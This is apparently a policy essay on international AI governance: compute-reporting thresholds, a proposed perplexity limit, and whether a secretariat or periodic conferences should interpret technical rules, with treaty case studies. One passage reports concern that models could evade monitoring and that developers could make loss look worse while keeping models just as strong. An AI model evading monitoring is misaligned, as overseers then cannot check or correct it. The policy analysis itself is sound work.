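| When a modifier becomes a provider | On using more than a third of the original model's compute | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Reports | Compute estimate and method, to the European Commission | Safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents, to the state |
| Deadline | Two weeks from meeting the threshold or expecting to | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |

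Of these three laws, only the EU's makes developers report a compute figure. A provider must give the Commission its compute estimate and explain how it calculated it, according to PPC Land. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the counting rules.

California's SB 53 uses compute only to decide whom it covers. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, those companies also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, in December 2025 after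 agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

The United States had a broader reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

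### One model, four totals

Tarn's main run used about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Tarn also used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for synthetic data (training examples written by another model) and 8 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Main run and synthetic data | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
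| Main run and reinforcement learning | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All three | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Under the EU's AI Act, Tarn should fairly clearly count all three, because the preamble names synthetic data and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning before release is plainly meant to raise capabilities. California's list, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it, includes reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data. If states copied that list into a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵, Tarn's lawyers would argue for the third row, and a regulator might answer that generating the synthetic data was part of the original training run.

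The guidelines let a provider choose its own method, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If Tarn reports 1.05 × 10²⁵, the true figure may lie anywhere from about 7.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.36 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold, and all four of Tarn's totals fall in that range.

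The most natural reading is that the margin governs how careful the estimate must be, so Tarn cannot subtract 30% from 1.05 × 10²⁵ and claim to be under the threshold. The outcome is less clear if Tarn reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ in good faith and an auditor later calculates 1.2 × 10²⁵. Tarn's estimate was within the permitted error, but its model was over the threshold, so one government might excuse the late notice and another might fine Tarn for it.

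The threshold is somewhat flexible, which lowers the stakes. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes, and the European Commission (2025) can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Both options require a regulator that can use its judgement, and forty governments that shared only a numerical threshold would have no common regulator.

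The Commission's interpretation of the AI Act can change substantially without any amendment to the law. On the separate question of whether a model is "general-purpose" at all, its working paper suggested a criterion of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines, about three months later, raised it to 10²³, changing which models the law would reach. The change followed a public consultation and may well have been an improvement. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

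Better drafting can remove some of these disputes. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) address a different problem, limiting the compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies could then not spend their remaining compute on safety. But they suggest dropping some exemptions if experts find their longer definition hard to apply. A treaty faces a similar trade-off, because a cruder rule needs less interpretation but covers more work that nobody meant to restrict.

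### Why thresholds go stale

A compute threshold is useful only while compute tracks capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU guidelines require the developer of a distilled model to also count the compute used to train the original. But synthetic data also consists of another model's outputs, and developers who train on it count the compute used to generate it.

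The difference could decide Tarn's case. Suppose the older model that wrote Tarn's synthetic data took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Tarn's total stays at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it was generating data, but rises to 1.55 × 10²⁵ if it was distilling. The higher total is over the threshold even after taking off 30%.

Something like this has probably happened. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished its large Claude 3.5 Opus model but held it back, using it to write training data and help score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether Opus's compute belongs in Sonnet's total is debatable. The question is harder when the two models belong to different companies, because a developer that learns from a rival's outputs does not know how much compute the rival used. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows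 down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following closely, which include distillation, borrowed techniques and stolen secrets. None of these would appear in a compute report.

Later training can also push a model over a threshold after its release. By the count in the third row of the table, Tarn is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP under, and one more modest round of reinforcement learning would take it over. Under the EU rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A third of Tarn's compute is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the total was 9.1 × 10²⁴, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ if it was 1.05 × 10²⁵. Whether a customer that uses 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify Tarn takes on a provider's duties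 therefore depends on how someone else counted Tarn's compute.

None of the three laws counts as training the compute a model uses at run time, while it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and more of this work usually produces better answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was the way to more capable AI, just as developers were turning to run-time reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a similar shift towards reinforcement learning. Pretraining at OpenAI then improved rapidly in 2026, partly reversing the trend, so a threshold built around either stage would have looked misjudged within two years.

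Run-time compute may also later count as training compute. Suppose Tarn's model answers customers' questions for six months and Tarn then trains its next model on the best answers. Those answers are synthetic data, but Tarn generated them to serve customers. The AI Act's preamble refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", so a regulator would have to decide whether Tarn's original intention determines how the compute is counted.

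The strongest evidence that the thresholds are becoming outdated came in December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and often much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* attributes the figure to his colleague Jared Kaplan and omits the words "single training run". Those words matter because California adds up compute across training rounds. If the cumulative totals are also below 10²⁶, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under California law.

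Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them, according to the National Law Review. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuned models and let a new agency reset the compute figure from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. If states adopted the same threshold today but kept their own procedures for changing it, their thresholds would probably soon differ.

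### The perplexity dispute

In September 2026 the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies to agree on a framework, verifiable by third parties, for slowing development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) does not specify what the companies should measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring something other than compute.

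Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Developers usually quote its logarithm, also called pretraining loss. They calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower scores are better. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

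OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree not to go below a set score until they reach a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He concedes that developers use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, that it misses gains made outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date.

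A perplexity limit would capture efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because better algorithms lower a model's loss without using more FLOP.

The first disagreement was about what OpenAI's numbers meant. Two days after they appeared, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objected that the analysis should have included a mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment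 in compute, and to a smaller extent automation. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the change in slope was a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but thinks possible.

Differences in per-token scores could be an artefact of how developers split text into tokens, and OpenAI has itself changed methods since GPT-4. Suppose two models both score 0.8 per token, but the first model's tokens average four bytes of text and the second's average three. Converted to bits per byte, the first scores about 0.29 and the second about 0.38, so the first is clearly the better predictor. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. He also published a score of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's base models, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft uses the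 same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test set. Suleyman called that access a special case. The comparison shows that a common measurement is feasible, although this one depended on a competitor sharing its test set.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not register reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, on which higher is better. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

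| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a serious objection to using loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The index is also Anthropic's own, so a rival could dispute it as Kaplan disputed loss.

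Kaplan also objected that developers could alter training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he wants developers to also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) takes a similar view in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and would give monitoring and AI's share of the development work at least as much weight as performance.

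An interpreter could settle parts of this argument, such as which test text to use, how to convert between tokens, and whether a deliberately worsened score counts. It could choose between loss and a capability index only if governments had also given it the job of writing the standard. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all published sensitive figures within twelve days without a permanent body, which sceptics can cite as a reason not to create one. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic curves use different data and units, so only their shapes are comparable, and neither company has the standing to overrule the other's method. OpenAI's leaders followed up on 30 November with a call for industry-wide limits, but according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), they didn't name a number, a deadline or a referee.

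## What can a permanent secretariat do that a periodic conference cannot?

Most questions about a shared standard arise between conferences. A permanent secretariat can start work on them as soon as they arrive, and it can collect evidence that the governments in dispute would not accept from each other. A periodic conference is poorly placed to do either, but its answers carry more weight because they come from the states that wrote the rule. States choosing between the two have to decide how much delay and uncertainty they will accept to keep control.

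### Why agreements leave gaps

No treaty can list every case in advance. The drafters of the imaginary forty-state compute rule could name synthetic data, but not a training method that nobody has invented yet. When such a case arrives, each government can decide it alone, all of them can meet again, or they can let somebody else decide, which political scientists call delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, describe it as a state authorising an international body or other states to take part in decisions and actions that affect that state, and giving up some autonomy in return.

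*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) explains why states accept that cost by identifying two key properties of formal organisations, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that one body does work that governments would otherwise repeat or arrange in pairs. Forty governments would need 780 bilateral understandings to match their interpretations, while ten would need only 45. Independence means that the body can act with some autonomy from its members. A government that would not let a rival's officials read its companies' rental records might let neutral inspectors do so.

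Governments can do some of this without a permanent staff. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) studies bodies such as the G20, whose members meet regularly but employ no independent secretariat. It concludes that members can produce work jointly, pool information and coordinate on norms, but cannot create independence. The testing Network fits that description closely, since its members run joint tests and share common guidance, and a member government acts as coordinator.

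Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offer four conjectures to be tested against cases. They expect states to centralise more when they cannot see how others behave, when they are unsure of the facts about the world, when there are many of them, and when each is strongly tempted to cheat. To show how central information helps a large group, they cite the International Coffee Organization, which compiled importing countries' reports of what exporting countries had shipped. A compute body could similarly match cloud providers' records against developers' reports.

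Supporters and sceptics of a permanent secretariat disagree about the fourth condition. Koremenos and colleagues cite agreements on technical standards as a case with no enforcement problem, because nobody gains by departing from a common plug or file format. A conference and a shared document would be enough if AI evaluation standards worked the same way, but they stop doing so once a score or a FLOP count triggers a legal duty. A developer then gains from reporting a low number, and its home government may gain from accepting it.

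Even where all four conditions hold, Koremenos and colleagues expect states to stay wary because they fear that an agency will waste money or expand its own authority. But states can create a permanent staff and keep their vetoes. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, treat delegation to staff as a separate choice from pooling, in which states decide collectively and may give up their vetoes. A secretariat could prepare every interpretation while each member kept the power to block it.

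### How a conference can settle a meaning

International law already gives conferences a way to fill gaps in a treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), treaty interpreters must take into account later agreements among the parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. According to the International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, the parties must share an understanding that they know about and accept, but it need not be legally binding. Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction. Conflicting positions rule an agreement out. In a case on German external debts, for example, a tribunal would not infer a tacit understanding from the letters of several agencies because one of them, the Bank of England, had taken a different view.

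The Commission's conclusions are not themselves binding. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) took note of them and brought them to states' attention. Under them, though, the forty states could settle whether Tarn's 44 days of writing practice problems count as training by agreeing on a one-paragraph decision at their next meeting, without ratifying a new treaty.

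Periodic conferences already interpret the rules of environmental treaties. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*, found that conferences of the parties develop the content of their agreements and monitor compliance with them, although they are not international organisations in the traditional sense. At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had to decide when a chemical inside a container counted towards the limits, a question about as technical as any an AI body would face. They decided to count chemicals in shipping drums but not those in aerosol cans, because spraying from the can is the intended use.

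Agreement can also take a long time. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted a ban on exports from richer to poorer countries, then disagreed about how many ratifications it needed to take effect. They settled the question by consensus in 2011, and the ban took effect in 2019. A vote would not have given the same certainty, because the losing side would not have agreed to the interpretation. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions of the whaling commission as agreed interpretations, partly because Japan had not supported them.

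Interpretation has limits. At the Vienna negotiations in 1968, states voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have let the parties' subsequent practice modify a treaty. Lawyers still argue about what that vote meant, and courts give parties wide scope to interpret, but a conference that wanted to replace FLOP with perplexity would be legally safer amending its rule than reinterpreting it.

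Conferences also have practical advantages. Vabulas and Snidal list less loss of sovereignty, more flexibility, closer control of information and easier negotiation. States can also drop an informal body that has stopped being useful. Finance officials set up the Group of 22 in 1997, replaced it with the Group of 33 and then replaced that with the G20 in 1999. Closing two treaty organisations in two years would probably have been much harder.

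The preference for informality also has less attractive sources. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) write that powerful Western states found formal organisations rigid and expensive, and were tired of losing votes in them to developing states. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that informal bodies let officials in powerful states keep their autonomy and help politicians get around opponents at home. Conferences may therefore leave some states more in control than others. Vabulas and Snidal add that arrangements that are easy to make are also easy to abandon, and that skipping ratification removes the public debate that might have held governments to them.

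The environmental record is also weaker evidence for conferences than it first appears, because most of these treaties have a secretariat and specialist committees that prepare the decisions. The Montreal Protocol's parties, for example, already had preparatory work to draw on when they met in Helsinki.

### How long a question waits

A question that arises at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between meetings until the next conference. That is 30 months for a review conference held every five years, 6 months for an annual summit and 2 months for a body that meets three times a year.

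This sum leaves out most of what makes conferences slow. Delegations need papers in advance, and a question that misses the deadline has to wait for the next meeting. The members may also fail to agree. If the deadline falls L months before each meeting, and each meeting settles a question with probability p, the average wait becomes:

W = T/2 + L + T × (1/p − 1)

The table uses a two-month deadline and even odds of agreement at each meeting. Those figures are only illustrative.

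| Meetings | Average wait, T/2 | With the deadline | With the deadline and even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 30 months | 32 months | 92 months |
| Every year | 6 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| Three times a year | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Irregular meetings lengthen the average wait slightly, because a question that arises at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The gaps between the four AI summits were about 6, 9 and 12 months. Even spacing would have given an average wait of 4.5 months, but the actual spacing gives (6² + 9² + 12²) ÷ (2 × 27), or about 4.8. This difference matters less than the fact that each gap has been longer than the one before.

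A secretariat has less of an advantage when states can call a special meeting for an urgent question, in which case the formula doesn't apply. It also saves little time if its answers need the members' approval, because an office that drafts an answer in a month must still wait for the annual conference. The time saved depends on whether members let the office give provisional answers that stand until the conference meets. States could also meet more often without hiring anyone. Moving from a five-yearly review to three meetings a year cuts the wait in the last column by seven years, more than any secretariat could save on top of that.

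### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow a rough comparison of the two models. Each bans a whole class of weapon, and nearly every state has joined both. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on conferences and a tiny support unit, while the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on a permanent organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

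| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Staff | None of its own until 2006, then three, and four after 2022 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $2 million | Roughly €80 million |
| Meetings | Review conference about every five years, with shorter meetings between | Annual conference, and a 41-member council that meets several times a year |
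| Routine inspections | None | Around 240 industrial inspections in a normal year |
| If a state suspects a breach | It can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council | It can also demand an inspection |

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised its suspicions in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The conference had no inspectors to send to investigate, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

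States can now call a meeting faster, but this does not help much when they dispute the facts. In June 2022 Russia demanded consultations over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the parties met about two months later. They could not agree whether the accusations had any substance. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, and in November the Council rejected the request, with only China voting alongside Russia. Most governments did not believe the Russian claims, but no neutral body had the standing to examine and dismiss them.

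The small unit has still made a difference. Its staff remind governments to file the yearly reports that members promised each other in the 1980s, and help new members join. Reports rose from fewer than 70 a year before the unit existed to about 100 in the early 2020s, although campaigns by individual governments probably contributed. The unit has no mandate to check whether the reports are true, and around half of the members do not file one.

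The OPCW has achieved far more. Its inspectors verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of agents in total, and the last of these, in the United States, was destroyed by July 2023. Its staff have also made technical questions easier to settle. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, the British government asked the organisation for help, and it confirmed the identity of the nerve agent within about six weeks. Member states did not add that family of agents to the treaty's control lists until November 2019, 20 months after the poisoning.

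Syria shows how little member states may do when one of them breaks the rules. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on a Damascus suburb, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW staff never confirmed that its declaration was complete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights but imposed no heavier penalty. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW wanted to inspect more than 100 sites, several times the number his government had declared.

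The secretariat's leaders also have limited independence. In 2002 the OPCW's members, under pressure from the United States, voted to remove its first director-general, José Bustani. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. The OPCW can also inspect any site at short notice if a member demands it, but no member demanded an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

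The secretariat explains only part of the gap between the two treaties. Negotiators of the chemical treaty wrote detailed rules on declarations and inspections, so its staff had something to apply. The biological treaty has no such rules, so inspectors would have had no right to enter a laboratory. States tried to add them from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Biological weapons are also harder to monitor, because a militarily useful chemical arsenal runs to tonnes, while a small culture of bacteria can be grown into a weapon in equipment that also makes vaccines. The chemical treaty also came at the end of the Cold War, when the two countries with the largest stocks wanted to destroy them anyway, and the chemical industry helped to design the inspections.

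Compute reporting is more like the chemical weapons treaty, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Evaluations are closer to the biological weapons treaty, because the evidence is sensitive and much depends on the skill of the people handling it. Judging by the record of those treaties, a permanent staff would probably add more to compute reporting than to evaluations, and it would add little to either if states gave it no rules to apply.

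### How permanent staff go wrong

The OPCW's worst failures came mainly from its members. Others come from inside the institution. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that the rules and expertise which make international bureaucracies effective also dispose them to defeat their own purposes. They identify five mechanisms, which they call pathologies:

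- **Rules become ends in themselves.** UN missions have held elections that their own officials thought premature, because an election signals that a mission has succeeded.
- **Staff apply one formula everywhere.** Critics accuse the International Monetary Fund of prescribing budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis because it had done so in Latin America.
- **Exceptions become normal.** The UN refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only safely and voluntarily, and according to many commentators it lowered that bar over the years.
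- **The organisation becomes insulated** from the world outside it.
- **Its own divisions pull against each other,** each with its own professional culture.

An evaluation secretariat could go wrong in at least three ways. Its staff might keep running a test that every serious model already passes, because it keeps results comparable from year to year. They might apply a protocol designed for hacking evaluations to biology evaluations, where it fits badly. Or they might accept one late compute report for a good reason, then let late filing become the norm within three years.

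Barnett and Finnemore say that a vague mission, weak feedback from outside and strong professional cultures make these problems worse. Weak feedback is the most worrying of the three for AI. Until somebody gets hurt, a test that wrongly passes a dangerous model looks the same as one that works, so staff might not learn of their mistakes for years.

Barnett and Finnemore describe tendencies that may or may not appear in a particular body. For the third, they knew of no study of an international organisation and offered the refugee agency as a possible example. They also do not show that conferences do better, and an informal group can repeat last year's communiqué just as mindlessly. *Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations* suggests that more accountability could change the internal culture that causes at least some of these failures. For an AI body, that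 might mean publishing its interpretations with reasons and having outsiders audit its tests. A fixed expiry date for the body would answer the complaint that states rarely close an organisation once they have built it.

### Would a summit secretariat help?

Without permanent staff, the AI summits have changed subject with the host. The parts that lasted are those that people work on between meetings, such as the Network and the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, with staff support from the British government's AI institute. A permanent secretariat would give the summits their own staff to work between meetings.

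A permanent secretariat's staff could keep the adopted texts together, list the questions each summit left open and put them on the next agenda. Past hosts would have less influence over it than over a national team that disbands after the summit. But new hosts would lose some control over the agenda. Vabulas and Snidal observe that a rotating secretariat requires states to give up less sovereignty than a permanent one, while a rotating host often wants more say over the agenda. A government that spends heavily on a summit may not welcome a list of questions left over from earlier ones.

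Vabulas and Snidal do not count conference series even as informal organisations, because attendees are guests of the host, not members. The AI summits work this way. To set up a secretariat, governments would have to settle which states it serves, who pays for it and who can dismiss its head. They would therefore first have to agree on a membership, which they have avoided since 2023.

Members could make the staff useful without giving them much power by letting the secretariat circulate a draft interpretation and treat it as accepted unless a member objected within two months. The UN General Assembly used a similar procedure, with a 72-hour limit, when the pandemic kept delegates apart in 2020. Allowing a month for drafting, the secretariat could settle a question within three months of its arising, compared with 20 months for the annual conference in the last column of the table. The Commission's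 view that silence can amount to acceptance gives this procedure some legal basis, particularly if members agree in advance that they must speak up. Since one objection would stop a draft, the procedure suits questions unlikely to divide members, such as how many tokens an agent may use in a test, but it would do little to settle whether doubtful scores count against the developer.

Specialised committees can also provide continuity. *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy* (Giesen, Gehring and colleagues, 2025) examines the widespread practice of having committees of member-state representatives prepare an organisation's decisions. Such a committee could meet by video every few weeks and would leave the work with national experts. But those experts would still answer to their own governments, and none of them could inspect a rival's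 data centre.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network and the summits in stages. It would start with joint evaluations, then develop safeguards at the summits, and only later monitor compliance and try out data-centre inspections. He expects this to take years or decades. The world trade system also developed in stages. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with a secretariat borrowed from a planned organisation that never opened, and it became the World Trade Organization in 1995, once members wanted stronger enforcement.

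The trade case took 47 years, though, and its members had a detailed set of tariff rules from the first day. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why states give informal bodies more authority over time, even though a main attraction of such bodies is that they limit how much authority states can give them. Vabulas and Snidal warn that this process is not automatic, and that trying to formalise a working arrangement can damage it. That is a risk for the Network, whose ten members are few enough to settle most things by talking. The summits, with many more governments and no settled membership, have less to lose from formalisation.

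## How have existing bodies interpreted technical rules?

Most committees and secretariats prepare decisions that governments then make. A few bodies also interpret technical rules when the text does not settle a case. The table covers four of them, which differ most in what members can do about an interpretation they dislike.

| | Who may ask | Who answers | Does the answer bind? | How can members reverse it? |
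|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A state under inspection; the secretariat can also act unprompted | The secretariat, then the 35-state Board of Governors if states object | The agency acts on it, though some states dispute its authority | A Board decision; arbitration in some disputes |
| IFRS Interpretations Committee | Anyone | 14 accounting specialists, by simple majority | Yes, where national law requires the standards | Four members of the accounting standards board can block it, or the board can amend the standard |
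| Basel Committee | Mostly bank supervisors and assessment teams | The Committee, after expert drafting | No | The Committee can revise the answer or the standard |
| Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Governments in a trade dispute | Three of its seven members | Yes, unless every WTO member agrees to reject it | Three-quarters of members can adopt a different interpretation |

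### Nuclear material

The IAEA checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons dates from the early 1970s and requires timely detection if a state diverts "significant quantities" of material. The agreement does not say how much that is, but the agency later set the amount, on expert advice, at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility that a state could make a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

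People often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum a bomb needs, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out. Critics think the real minimum is much lower. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates that a skilled designer could make a small weapon from 1 kg of plutonium, and that even an unskilled one would need only about 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb. If those estimates are right, a state could divert less than a significant quantity and still build a weapon. The IAEA still uses its figures to set inspection goals, perhaps partly because lower ones would require more visits and finer measurements at every large plant.

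The IAEA's significant quantity resembles a compute threshold, because each uses a physical amount as a proxy for a danger that is hard to measure directly. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, so a figure from the 1970s remains usable. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster, so an AI body would have to revisit its number far more often than the IAEA has.

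The IAEA's most contested interpretation followed the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site where they had routinely checked the material Iraq declared. Until then the agency had mostly checked whether declarations were correct. According to a 1995 IAEA account, its Board took a series of decisions from 1992 "re-affirming" that the agency must also check whether declarations were complete.

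Lawyers still argue about whether the Board reaffirmed an old duty or created a new one. The agreement says safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which supports the wider reading. Laura Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) defended the agency's authority on the basis of the existing agreements. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) called this a revisionist argument, championed by the United States since the Gulf War, that contradicted the earlier common understanding of the agency's powers. Critics can also point out that most of the agreement's detailed procedures concern material a state has declared.

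In 1993 the agency relied on this wider reading to demand access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had claimed the authority to look for hidden material but had few practical means of finding it, so the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors into additional places at short notice.

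Critics ask why states needed a new treaty, the Additional Protocol, if their existing safeguards agreements already covered undeclared material. Supporters of that interpretation answer that the duty to check is separate from the tools for checking. The supporters' view seems better, but it also shows how little the interpretation achieved alone. Each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have done so. The International Atomic Energy Agency drew safeguards conclusions for 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For a state without nuclear weapons that has not accepted the protocol, the usual conclusion still covers only declared material.

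The secretariat met resistance again in 2013, when it described how it would plan inspections around an overall picture of each state instead of a uniform checklist. Rockwood calls the reaction "decidedly vitriolic", and some states reopened the argument over undeclared material. At members' request, the IAEA (2014) issued a long clarification the next year, insisting that the approach stayed within its existing legal framework. The secretariat might have avoided some of this resistance by consulting members before it settled the method.

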